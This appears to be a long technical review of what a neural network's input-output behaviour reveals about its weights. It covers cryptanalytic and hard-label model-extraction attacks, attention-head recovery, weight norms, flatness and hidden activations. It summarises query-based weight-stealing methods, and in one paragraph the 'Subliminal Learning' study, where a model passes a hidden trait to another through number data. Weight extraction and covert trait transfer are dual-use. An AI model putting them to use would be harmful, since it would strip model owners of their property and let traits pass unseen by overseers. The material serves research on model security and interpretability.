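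### When only labels are visible

Labels contain less information than raw outputs. Adding the same function to every class's raw output, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, never changes which one is largest, so labels cannot fully determine the final layer. Labels can still reveal hidden neurons, because the decision boundary (the inputs at which the top two classes tie) generally bends where it crosses a crease.

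*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), by Chen and colleagues, presents the first attack of this kind. It reports needing several hours on one processor core for a network of 100,000 parameters, but the attack's running time grows exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by a second team that includes Carlini, removes the exponential step and reports extracting nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons.

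Two papers qualify both halves of that result. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack. An attacker can find its weights using inputs at which it switches between active and inactive, but this becomes exponentially harder with depth. They proposed inferring the weights from their effect on deeper layers instead. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that the experiments on trained networks had read the networks' internal states to find the signs. A later demonstration without such access used artificial weights rather than trained ones.

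Their 2026 attack uses only labels throughout, and they know of no earlier one that does so on trained deep ReLU networks. It finds the signs from data already collected for other purposes, and recovers unreachable weights from creases in the next layer. They tested it on four networks with hidden layers of sixteen neurons, trained on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. It recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of random inputs. Once rescaled to length one, every recovered weight vector was within 0.00001 of the true one. None of the four networks contained an always-active neuron, so the experiment did not test the hardest case.

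| Source | Network | Output seen | Queries | Match with the original's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, eight hidden layers of 8 | Raw numbers | 930 million | Within 0.04% on 74% of inputs |
| Liu and colleagues | MNIST, eight hidden layers of 8 | Raw numbers | 300 million | Within 0.003% on 75% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | MNIST, four hidden layers of 16 | Labels | 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.5% of inputs |
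| Ito and colleagues | MNIST, six hidden layers of 16 | Labels | 106 billion | Same label on 99.9% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, four hidden layers of 16 | Labels | 5.3 billion | Same label on all 100,000 inputs tested |
| Ito and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, six hidden layers of 16 | Labels | 106 billion | Same label on 99.7% of inputs |

The six-layer networks have about 14,000 parameters, so the attack spent some 7.5 million queries on each parameter. Going from four hidden layers to six added only 544 parameters but multiplied the number of queries by twenty. (The increase partly reflects a choice to collect twenty times as many measurements.)

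### Recovering the architecture too

These attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* that the architecture of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across an image, can be inferred from its weights. A neuron whose filter covers a 5 × 5 patch of the image has zero weights everywhere else, so the pattern of zeros shows the filter's size. They recovered the convolutional architecture exactly in every network they tested. For a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, recovering the architecture and weights from raw outputs took about 1.5 million queries.

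An older method finds the layer sizes by training new networks. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Simsek and Gerstner (2024) trained several networks, each larger than the target, to imitate its outputs. They then grouped the neurons from all the networks by their incoming weights. Weight vectors that recur across networks correspond to neurons in the target, while those of the surplus neurons vary. The method works for all common activation functions. It recovered the weights of trained shallow and deep networks with fewer than 10% extra neurons per layer.

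Imitation alone would not have been enough, because many different networks can imitate the same one. Biswas and colleagues reconstructed networks from partly recovered weights, then trained the remaining weights to match the original's labels. One reconstruction matched the original's labels on every input in the evaluation set, although the researchers had recovered the weight directions of only 139 of its 256 hidden neurons. Only about half of those had the correct sign, so many neurons were active on the wrong side of their creases. The task, sorting points into well-separated clusters, was easy enough for networks with quite different weights to solve perfectly.

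The opposite also happened. For a CIFAR-10 network with a variant of ReLU, Biswas and colleagues recovered 807 of 832 weight directions, but the reconstruction agreed with the original on only 58% of images. Here too, the signs were little better than guesses. (Their extraction step used gradients, hidden activations and true weights that an ordinary user can't see, so these numbers do not measure what queries alone can achieve.)

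### Learning attention from queries

A single attention head is easy to recover if one can feed it any vectors. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a head that returns one number, computed at the last position of the sequence. For a given input, the output depends only on a matrix W, the product of the query and key matrices, and a vector v, which combines the value and output weights.

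When the input sequence is a single vector x, all the attention goes to x and the output is x·v, so querying each coordinate direction gives v. With two vectors, the softmax reduces to a function with a known inverse, so each output gives one linear equation for the entries of W.

Suppose the vectors are single numbers and the sequence (1) returns 3, so v = 3. In the sequence (2, 1), the first position receives attention α = 1/(1 + e<sup>−W</sup>), and the output is 3(1 + α). If the output is 5.25, then α = 0.75 and W = ln 3, or about 1.10. For vectors of width d, the method needs d + d<sup>2</sup> queries, or 590,592 when d = 768.

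Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that the parameters of multi-head attention are not unique, but their counterexample relies on heads that happen to share the same W. Such heads behave like duplicate neurons, in that only the sum of their vectors v affects the output. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge these heads and drop any merged head whose v is zero. The network's input-output behaviour then determines the remaining heads, up to their order.

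They also give an algorithm for finding it. The difficulty is that the observer sees only the sum of the heads' outputs. The algorithm queries sequences that contain one altered vector and m copies of another. Compared with the output for a single copy, the altered vector changes the output by

c<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>/(m + r<sub>1</sub>) + c<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub>/(m + r<sub>2</sub>) + …,

with one term per head, where r depends on the head's W and c on its v. With one head, changes of 1.5 at m = 1 and 1.2 at m = 2 can only come from r = 3 and c = 2. With H heads, 2H such answers determine all the terms, and further queries establish which terms belong to the same head.

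The theorem assumes exact answers, and in experiments the algorithm depended heavily on their precision. With answers accurate to 180 digits, it recovered every head in every test, including a layer of eight heads and width 128, which took 524,273 queries. The errors were below 10<sup>−100</sup>. Kim and Kim then rounded the answers to ordinary double precision, about 16 digits. At width 3, the algorithm still succeeded in 99 of 100 runs with two heads, but in only one of 100 with four heads and in none with eight. The exact function contains the information needed to recover the weights, but rounding removes detail that this algorithm requires. The tests used randomly generated layers, and a different algorithm might work better with rounded answers.

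Work on production language models has recovered much less of the network. Kim and Kim credit a 2024 paper by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues with recovering the width of such models and the matrix of their final layer. This matrix turns the last hidden vector into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. If the hidden vector has 4,096 entries, all possible lists of scores lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Counting the independent directions among the observed lists of scores therefore gives the width. These directions also give the matrix, but only up to multiplication by an invertible matrix, which a corresponding change in the hidden vector can cancel.

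The two attention papers of 2026 go beyond the final layer, but in much simpler models. Their algorithms require inputs made of arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. Under additional conditions, they extend to a transformer with one layer, whereas a large language model has dozens. Neither paper recovers the attention weights of a production model.

### What finite testing leaves open

Suppose that someone has a list of inputs and outputs and a network that fits them all. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, give a test for whether any nearby weight setting, other than a rescaled copy, would fit equally well. First, fix one outgoing weight of every hidden neuron, which removes the freedom to rescale. Then calculate how each output on the list responds to a small change in each remaining parameter, and arrange the results in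 a matrix. If the rank of the matrix equals the number of remaining parameters, the list determines the weights locally. (The test excludes certain degenerate weight settings.)

In the one-neuron network with an output bias c added, three inputs are enough to determine the weights, but only if they fall on both sides of the crease. With the outgoing weight fixed at 2, the function is 2·max(0, wx + b) + c. Where the neuron is active, the derivatives with respect to w, b and c are 2x, 2 and 1. The neuron is active at the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and the matrix has rank 2 because b and c both just shift the output, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Replacing the input 3 with 0, where the neuron is inactive, adds the row (0, 0, 1). This raises the rank to 3, so the list determines the weights.

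The rank condition also gives a minimum number of inputs. The 784-input network described earlier has 89,410 parameters after accounting for rescalings and returns ten numbers per input, so the condition requires at least 8,941 inputs. Meeting the condition rules out only nearby weight settings, and a very different setting might still give the same outputs on all of those inputs.

In a related paper, *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) give conditions under which two networks that agree on a suitable region of the input space must have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling, and so agree everywhere. This rules out alternatives with distant weights as well as nearby ones. Bona-Pellissier et al. argue that interpreting a network's layers is more meaningful when the function determines the weights in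 this way.

Near-agreement is much weaker evidence than exact agreement. Consider the three-neuron network

n·max(0, x) − 2n·max(0, x − 1/n<sup>2</sup>) + n·max(0, x − 2/n<sup>2</sup>).

The network's output is a single triangular bump of height 1/n. For n = 1,000, the output never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1,000, which requires large weights. Its outputs are almost indistinguishable from those of a network whose weights are all zero. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a general theorem of this kind by Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender. For any architecture with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer, there is a sequence of networks whose outputs shrink towards zero everywhere while the weights needed to produce them grow without limit.

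Random testing can still bound how often two networks disagree. One of Ito and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST reconstructions matched the original network on all 100,000 random-noise inputs. By a standard statistical rule, this gives 95% confidence that the two disagree on fewer than about 0.003% of such inputs. The bound does not apply to photographs of clothes.

Exact equivalence can still be hard to decide when both sets of weights are known. A ReLU network can encode a logical formula, with one input per variable. For an input a, max(0, a) represents "A" and max(0, −a) represents "not A". Addition represents "or", and the minimum represents "and", which ReLU neurons can compute because min(p, q) = p − max(0, p − q). For a formula that joins "or" clauses with "and", the output is positive exactly when the signs of the inputs make the formula true. For example, "A and not A" becomes min(max(0,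 a), max(0, −a)), which is zero for every a.

A logical formula can be turned into a ReLU network that outputs zero everywhere exactly when nothing can make the formula true. A fast general method for deciding whether two ReLU networks are equivalent could compare this network with one that always outputs zero, and so decide whether the formula can be true. That problem has no fast solution unless P = NP. Gegenfurtner and colleagues' polynomial-time algorithm is consistent with this result because it covers certain networks with two hidden layers and generic weights. The networks built from formulas can be deeper, and their weights satisfy many exact relationships that generic weights do not.

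Recovery can be even harder for an observer limited to queries. A formula such as "A and not B and C and …" with 100 variables is true for only one combination of values, so its network outputs zero unless all 100 inputs have the right signs. The network needs only about 200 neurons, but there are 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) combinations of signs, and each query can test only one. Without a hint about the right combination, an observer would almost certainly never distinguish the network from one that always outputs zero.

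## Can weight norms and flatness be inferred from behaviour?

Researchers have used weight norms and flatness to explain why some trained networks do better than others on new data. Flatness measures how little a network's training error grows when its weights change slightly. Neither can be inferred from behaviour alone, because rescaling a neuron changes both without changing what the network computes. But behaviour does determine the smallest norm a network computing the same function could have, and an observer who also knows how the network was trained can sometimes work out the actual norm.

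### A lower limit on the norm

The usual starting point is the sum of the squared weights, excluding biases. The networks 2·max(0, 3x − 1) and 6·max(0, x − 1/3) compute the same function, but the sum is 4 + 9 = 13 for the first and 36 + 1 = 37 for the second. Therefore, no set of input-output queries can reveal the sum.

The possible values do have a lower limit. Every network in this fibre has an incoming weight t and an outgoing weight 6/t, and

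t<sup>2</sup> + 36/t<sup>2</sup> = (t − 6/t)<sup>2</sup> + 12.

The sum is smallest, at 12, when both weights equal √6 (about 2.45), and it grows without limit as t becomes very large or very small.

In one of the essay's propositions, Flyxion wrongly claims that rescaling can bring the norm of any weight setting below any positive number. The norm is the sum of absolute values, which for these two weights never falls below 2√6, or about 4.9, because shrinking one weight makes the other grow. Rescaling can still make a single weight as small as one likes, which is enough for Flyxion's objection to magnitude pruning, the practice of deleting a network's smallest weights on the assumption that they matter least. With t = 0.001, the incoming weight is tiny compared with the outgoing weight of 6,000, but deleting the incoming weight would make the function constant.

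### The cheapest network for a given function

The lower limit is a property of the function, and there is a formula for it. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, define the cost of a network as half the sum of its squared weights. The cost of a function is then the smallest cost at which ReLU networks with one hidden layer, however wide, can compute it or approximate it arbitrarily well. For a function of one input, they prove that this minimum cost is the larger of two numbers:

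- the total bending, which is the sum of all changes in slope, each counted as positive
- the slope at the far left plus the slope at the far right, ignoring the sign of the result.

In the example, the slope changes once, from 0 to 6, so both numbers are 6. That is half of 12, so extra neurons cannot lower the limit.

The first number comes from the same inequality as before. A neuron with incoming weight v and outgoing weight u adds (u<sup>2</sup> + v<sup>2</sup>)/2 to the penalty. This is at least |uv|, the size of the bend the neuron contributes, and the neurons together must supply all the bending in the function. The second number matters for functions that hardly bend. The function x has no bends, but the smallest penalty for the pair of neurons that computes it is 2, wherever their shared crease lies. A function can therefore have more than one network with the smallest penalty.

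Savarese and colleagues also prove that no fit to a set of data points has a smaller norm than joining them with straight lines, so an observer can get a lower bound on the norm from a few queries. The four queries used earlier returned 0, 0, 10 and 16 at x = −1, 0, 2 and 3. The lines between these points have slopes 0, 5 and 6, so the total bending is at least 6. In any ReLU network with one hidden layer that gives these outputs, whatever its width, the squared weights therefore sum to at least 12.

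No list of queries gives an upper bound, even on the minimum cost, because the function could do anything between the points tested. For example, the queries could miss the tiny triangular bump from the previous section. With n = 1,000, the bump's slope goes from 0 to 1,000, then to −1,000, then back to 0. These changes add up to 4,000, which is its minimum cost.

With several inputs the cost can be infinite. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, worked out the minimum cost for this case, using a network with one additional linear unit whose weights are free of charge. They found a function of two inputs that no sequence of networks with one hidden layer can approximate arbitrarily well at bounded cost, although a network with two hidden layers computes it cheaply. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data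 Science*, use the pyramid

max(0, 1 − |x<sub>1</sub>| − |x<sub>2</sub>|)

as their example. With two hidden layers, nine weights of size 1 are enough. With one hidden layer, every neuron's crease runs across the whole plane, whereas the pyramid's creases stop at its edges. Better and better approximations can hide the surplus creases, but only with ever larger norms.

The minimum squared weight norm therefore depends on the permitted depth as well as on the function. Ongie and Parhi prove that doubling a function's output doubles this minimum in a network with one hidden layer, but multiplies it by only √2 in a network with three. Limiting the width can also raise the minimum, and *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) defines a separate version of it for networks of limited width.

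The main reason for studying the minimum sum of squared weights needed to represent a function is weight decay, a common training method that penalises this sum. Among networks that compute the same function, those with the smallest sum receive the smallest penalty. So if the network is wide enough and training finds the best solution, training with weight decay amounts to looking for a function that fits the data and can be represented with a low sum of squared weights.

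### Path norms

The minimum weight norm can be hard to calculate for a deep network, and a path norm is an easier alternative. A path runs from one input to one output through one neuron in each layer. To get the path norm, one multiplies the weights along each path, squares the products, adds them up and takes the square root. Rescaling a neuron does not change the path norm, because the changes to its incoming and outgoing weights cancel on every path through it. Both one-neuron networks have a single path whose weights multiply to 6, so both have a path norm of 6.

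A large network has far too many paths to list, but its path norm can be computed without listing them. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) gives a figure of about 10<sup>53</sup> paths for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. In a plain layered network, one can square every weight, remove the biases and feed in an input of all ones, and the outputs will add up to the squared path norm. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended path norms to networks with biases, pooling and connections that skip layers.

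Path norms still fail the fibre test in general, because weights can change in ways other than rescaling without changing the function. The network max(0, h<sub>1</sub> − 2h<sub>2</sub> − 1), with h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x<sub>1</sub>) and h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, x<sub>2</sub>), has two paths with non-zero products, 1 and −2, so its path norm is √5, or about 2.24. The equivalent network described earlier, whose first neuron responds to x<sub>1</sub> − 2x<sub>2</sub>, has three such paths, with products 1, −2 and 2, so its path norm is 3. Behaviour does determine the path norm of an identifiable network, where reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve the function.

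Correcting for rescaling is useful even when other symmetries remain. According to *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024), rescaling can make the ordinary distance between two weight settings arbitrarily large without changing the function either one computes. A bound on the difference between their outputs can therefore be uselessly loose if it relies on this distance. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) reports that accounting for rescaling often makes an otherwise empty guarantee about a network's errors on new data informative.

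### Flatness and rescaling

Training searches for weights with a low loss, which measures the network's errors on the training examples. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) proposed that networks at flat minima do better on new data. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling changes a ReLU network's flatness without changing its function, and therefore without changing its performance on new data.

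A common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in the direction of each weight and bias. Suppose that the only training example is x = 1 with target 4, which both one-neuron networks fit exactly, and that the loss is half the squared error. If u is the outgoing weight and h the hidden activation, the output changes at rate h as the outgoing weight changes, and at rate u as the incoming weight or the bias changes. The trace is the sum of the squares of these rates, h<sup>2</sup> + 2u<sup>2</sup>. It comes to 4 + 8 = 12 for the first network and 4/9 + 72, or about 72.4, for the second. (The 12 has nothing to do with the lower limit on the norm.)

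Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make a minimum with some curvature arbitrarily sharp, but this does not imply that rescaling can make it arbitrarily flat. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) states that the trace can become arbitrarily small as well as arbitrarily large, but in the one-neuron example it never falls below 11.3. The trace reaches this value at t ≈ 3.57, whereas the norm is smallest at t ≈ 2.45, so the flattest network in the fibre is not the one with the smallest norm.

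Another definition of flatness uses the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays nearly the same. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite at every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers. This makes the measure constant on fibres, but also the same for good networks and bad ones. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) argues that a useful measure must be unaffected by rescaling, but that many such measures may have little to do with performance on new data.

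One way to correct the trace is to multiply each rate of change by the size of its weight, which measures the effect of changing every weight by the same percentage. In both one-neuron networks, the three products have sizes 4, 6 and 2, and their squares add up to 56. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use measures of this kind in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*.

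Transformers need a more thorough correction because whole matrices can cancel within an attention head, not just single factors. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that this larger symmetry is why earlier studies found only a weak link between flatness and performance in transformers. Their measure follows curved shortest paths, called geodesics, in a geometry that accounts for the symmetries. A first-order approximation to these paths gives the existing adaptive measures. When they included the higher-order terms, the measure correlated strongly with performance on new data for transformers that classify images and text.

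Cheng and colleagues tested sixteen pairs of measures, each combining one measure of sharpness with one of complexity, on networks with different architectures, training methods and datasets. One complexity measure, the "function norm", is calculated only from a network's raw outputs on a fixed set of inputs, so it is constant on fibres. It explained differences in performance more robustly than the measures based on weights. But the plain weight norm also worked well in some settings, such as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay. The weight norm can be informative even though it varies within a fibre, because training makes some points on a fibre much more likely than others.

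### What the training method reveals

Suppose an observer knows that training applied weight decay to both weights of the one-neuron network, but not to its bias, and continued until the weights stopped changing. Moving along the fibre doesn't change the loss on the training examples, so only the penalty can move the weights along it. They therefore stop only where the penalty is smallest on the fibre, which is where the incoming and outgoing weights have the same size. The observer can conclude that both weights are about 2.45, the bias is about −0.82 and the hidden activation at x = 1 is about 1.63, none of which can be inferred from the function alone.

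Savarese and colleagues observed the same effect when they trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons to fit ten points, using very light weight decay. The two networks learned different functions, but both reached a weight penalty of 4.35, the lowest with which any network could fit the points. Their actual norms were therefore the smallest that their functions allowed.

Without weight decay, the scale depends on the initial weights. Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Because the loss is constant along the fibre, the gradient has no component in that direction, and it follows that

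(outgoing weight)<sup>2</sup> − (incoming weight)<sup>2</sup> − (bias)<sup>2</sup>

keeps the same value throughout training. The value is −6 for the first network and about 34.9 for the second, so gradient flow could not have produced both from the same initial weights. If training started with all three numbers close to zero, the value stays close to zero, and the observer can deduce that t is about 2.39. Gradient flow preserves an imbalance between incoming and outgoing weights, while weight decay removes it.

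These inferences are only as reliable as their assumptions about how the network was trained. For example, an engineer could rescale its neurons after training without changing its outputs.

### What one more training step reveals

The earlier training step towards a target of 5 distinguished the two one-neuron networks, and such a step can also reveal how their weights are scaled. The table shows what happens to the weights when the target is 3, again with x = 1 and step size 0.01.

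| Network | Outgoing weight | Incoming weight | Bias | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| First, after | 1.98 | 2.98 | −1.02 | 3.88 |
| Second, before | 6 | 1 | −0.333 | 4 |
| Second, after | 5.993 | 0.94 | −0.393 | 3.28 |

The outputs fall by about 0.12 and 0.72, which are the two traces calculated above, 12 and 72.4, multiplied by the step size. Queries to the original networks could not reveal their sharpness, but the change in outputs after a single step does.

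An observer who already knows the function can now work out the weights. A fall of 0.12 is consistent with only two values of t, 3 and about 4.24. A query at x = 2 distinguishes them, because the updated network returns 9.78 if t is 3 and 9.74 if t is about 4.24.

Flyxion sums up the essay by saying that networks with the same function have the same meaning and therefore the same "generalization, compression, and dynamics". The claim about generalization is correct, since performance on new data depends only on the function. The claim about dynamics is false for ordinary gradient descent, as the table shows and as Flyxion acknowledges elsewhere in the essay. But it holds, at least for very small steps, for the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the function changes.

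Lebeurrier and colleagues use the difference to speed up training, by rescaling a network's initial weights without changing its function. On CIFAR-10, the original network needed 1.5 times as many passes through the data as the rescaled one to reach the same accuracy.

### Equal behaviour, different neighbours

Some differences in geometry are unrelated to scale. The networks 0·max(0, x) and 5·max(0, 0·x − 1) both output zero everywhere. In the first, the neuron is active for positive inputs, so any change to the outgoing weight changes the output. In the second, the neuron stays inactive on inputs between −1 and 1 when the weights change slightly, so the output there remains zero. If the correct answer is always zero, the loss on these inputs is completely flat around the second network but not around the first.

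In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) study this kind of difference for Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of computer programs. A universal Turing machine runs a program by reading its code from a tape. They let the machine misread each entry of the code with some probability. These probabilities vary continuously, like the weights of a network. An ordinary program is a point in this space where all errors have probability zero. The loss at any point measures how well the noisy program predicts the right answers.

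For each entry i of the code and each input x, let g<sub>i</sub>(x) be the number of ways a single misreading of that entry leads to a wrong output. Murfet and Troiani replace the loss with a simpler function that has the same geometry, and prove that this function's curvature in the directions i and j is proportional to the average of g<sub>i</sub>(x)g<sub>j</sub>(x) over the inputs.

Three programs can give the same answers on two equally likely inputs but differ in the flatness of their loss. Let e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> be the error probabilities for two entries of the code. In the first program, each entry matters for a different input, and the simplified loss is e<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/2 + e<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>/2 to second order. In the second, both entries matter for both inputs, and the loss is (e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>, which has no curvature in the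 direction where one probability rises as the other falls. The third repeats its calculation and takes a majority vote, so no single error can change the answer and all the second-order terms vanish. Murfet and Troiani include error correction among their own examples, and argue more generally that the geometry around a program reflects its internal structure. They support the general claim only with examples, since there is no agreed definition of internal structure to test it against.

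The geometry affects learning. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over all the noisy programs and updates it on examples. A program ends up with more probability around it if many of its neighbours also predict well, so inference can favour one of two programs whose predictions are identical. An observer who queries only the original program still cannot distinguish it from others in the same fibre, because the observer never sees how the neighbours behave.

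Experiments on language models in 2025 showed a related effect of a network's position in weight space. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these numbers also became fonder of owls, though the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

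They also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the shared initial weights by a small change δ, and that the student takes a small training step from those initial weights to imitate the teacher's output on some input. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, and for squared error the student's weights move in the direction J<sup>T</sup>Jδ. The inner product of this direction with δ is |Jδ|<sup>2</sup>, which is never negative, so the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the input. This is not guaranteed if the student starts from different weights, even if it is trained on the same outputs.

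## How much do a network's outputs reveal about its hidden activations?

In an identifiable ReLU network, the outputs determine every hidden activation except for the order and scale of the neurons. In a linear network, the outputs determine hardly anything about the hidden activations. Under a mild condition, a language model's next-word probabilities determine its last hidden vector up to an invertible linear map. No comparable theorem covers earlier layers.

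### What passes through a nonlinearity

Suppose that applying an invertible matrix A to a layer's weighted sums before the activation function has the same effect as applying some matrix B after it. A can be any invertible matrix if the layer is linear, but if the layer uses a ReLU, A can only reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors.

First, let one sum be −1 and the others 0. ReLU turns them all into 0, and B times 0 is 0, so applying A and then ReLU must also give 0. A negative entry in the matching column of A would turn the −1 into a positive number, which ReLU would keep, so A has no negative entries. Next, let one sum be 1, another −t for some positive t, and the rest 0. ReLU turns −t into 0, so the result can't depend on t. If a row of A had positive entries a and b in those two columns, that row would give max(0, a − bt), which does depend on t. So each row of A has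 a single non-zero entry, and A can only reorder and rescale the sums.

Godfrey and colleagues worked out the permitted matrices for seven activation functions. For the sigmoid and for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that many transformers use, the permitted matrices can only reorder the neurons.

The function of an identifiable ReLU network determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling of neurons, so it also determines each neuron's activation on every input, up to one positive factor per neuron. Someone who has extracted the weights by querying the network can run the copy to find which inputs activate a neuron, which activate it most, and whether one activates it twice as strongly as another. They cannot tell whether neuron 5 is more active than neuron 9 on the same input, because the factors are unknown. They can still tell how much each neuron in the last hidden layer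 contributes to the output, because multiplying its activation by its outgoing weight cancels the factor.

Parameter settings that compute the same function can produce different activations, but in an identifiable ReLU network these differ only in the scale and order of the neurons. Flyxion's objection to studying individual neurons does not apply to these networks, because the function determines the neurons up to those differences. The objection is stronger when a network is not identifiable. For example, the behaviour of the earlier network max(0, h<sub>1</sub> − 2h<sub>2</sub> − 1) does not determine where its first neuron switches on.

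Godfrey and colleagues tested the calculation on small image classifiers. They applied a random matrix to one layer's weights and biases, froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. Retraining recovered much more of the original accuracy when the matrix only reordered and rescaled the layer's units than when it was a random rotation.

In another experiment, Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in a larger classifier matched a concept from a fixed list. Rotating the activations, which made each unit a mixture of neurons, reduced the count in a standard ResNet-50, but not in a version without the ReLU at the end of each block or in a ConvNeXt, a more recent design that also lacks a nonlinearity there. This supports the idea that the nonlinearity makes single neurons special, although the two networks without it had far fewer matching units even before rotation. ResNets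 and ConvNeXts also contain skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, and the researchers found no simple rule for how activations can vary inside such a block.

### An elephant in a linear network

A two-layer linear network computes W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>x, and its hidden activations are W<sub>1</sub>x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W<sub>1</sub> with QW<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> with W<sub>2</sub>Q<sup>-1</sup> changes the hidden activations to QW<sub>1</sub>x but leaves the output the same.

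Braun and colleagues built a linear network whose hidden activations form a picture of an elephant. The network's task was to place sixteen items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy. Each item was a random vector of sixteen numbers, and the 31 outputs indicated whether it was alive, a plant, a vegetable and so on. The network had sixteen hidden neurons, so its activations for all the items form a 16 × 16 grid that can be displayed as an image. The researchers chose first-layer weights that made this grid look roughly like an elephant, fitted the second layer to give the right answers, and used gradient descent to remove the remaining error. Sixteen random vectors of length sixteen span the whole input space, so linear networks that agree on these items agree on every input. The elephant network therefore gives the same outputs as any other linear network that solves the task, even if their hidden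 activations differ.

Braun and colleagues distinguish four kinds of weight settings that fit the training data as well as possible. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

| Kind of solution | Requirement besides fitting the data | Similarities between hidden activations |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Smallest product W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub> | Almost arbitrary |
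| Minimum representation norm | Smallest total size of the hidden activations and W<sub>2</sub> | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | Smallest total size of W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> | Unique |

All least-squares and minimum-weight-norm solutions compute the same function. The others are certain to agree only on the training inputs and combinations of them.

The last column refers to the similarity matrix, which contains the dot product of the hidden activations for each pair of inputs. Neuroscientists and AI researchers use such matrices to compare brains and networks whose neurons do not correspond one to one.

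A small example shows how minimising the norm determines this matrix. Suppose the input (1, 0) should produce the output (4, 0), and the input (0, 1) should produce the output (0, 1).

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations for (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden activations for (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Their dot product | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 10 | 36 |

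In both networks, the second layer converts the hidden activations into the right outputs. The first network has the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce those outputs. Any other network that produces them with the same sum has the same hidden activations after a rotation or reflection, which leaves the dot products between activations unchanged. Minimising the sum of squared weights therefore determines how similar the hidden activations for two inputs are, but not how any single neuron responds.

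In an identifiable ReLU network, the function determines what each neuron responds to, but not the matrix of similarities between the hidden activations for different inputs. Suppose two inputs give the hidden activations (1, 1) and (1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Multiplying the second neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but it changes the first vector to (1, 10) and reduces the cosine similarity to 0.10.

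### Robustness to noise

Networks that compute the same function give the same outputs on every input, including noisy and new ones. Robustness to input noise and accuracy on new data therefore can't favour one such network's hidden layer over another's. Braun and colleagues prove that in linear networks, robustness to input noise selects the least-squares solutions, whose hidden-layer similarity matrices can be almost anything.

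Noise in the weights has a different effect because it disturbs each layer separately. Noise in the second layer changes the output more when the hidden activations are large, and noise in the first layer changes it more when W<sub>2</sub> is large. For suitably scaled noise, the expected increase in the loss is proportional to the combined size of the hidden activations and W<sub>2</sub>, plus a constant. The minimum-representation-norm solutions are therefore the most robust to this noise. In the two-input example, equal and very small noise in every weight adds 3.6 times as much error in the second network as in the first.

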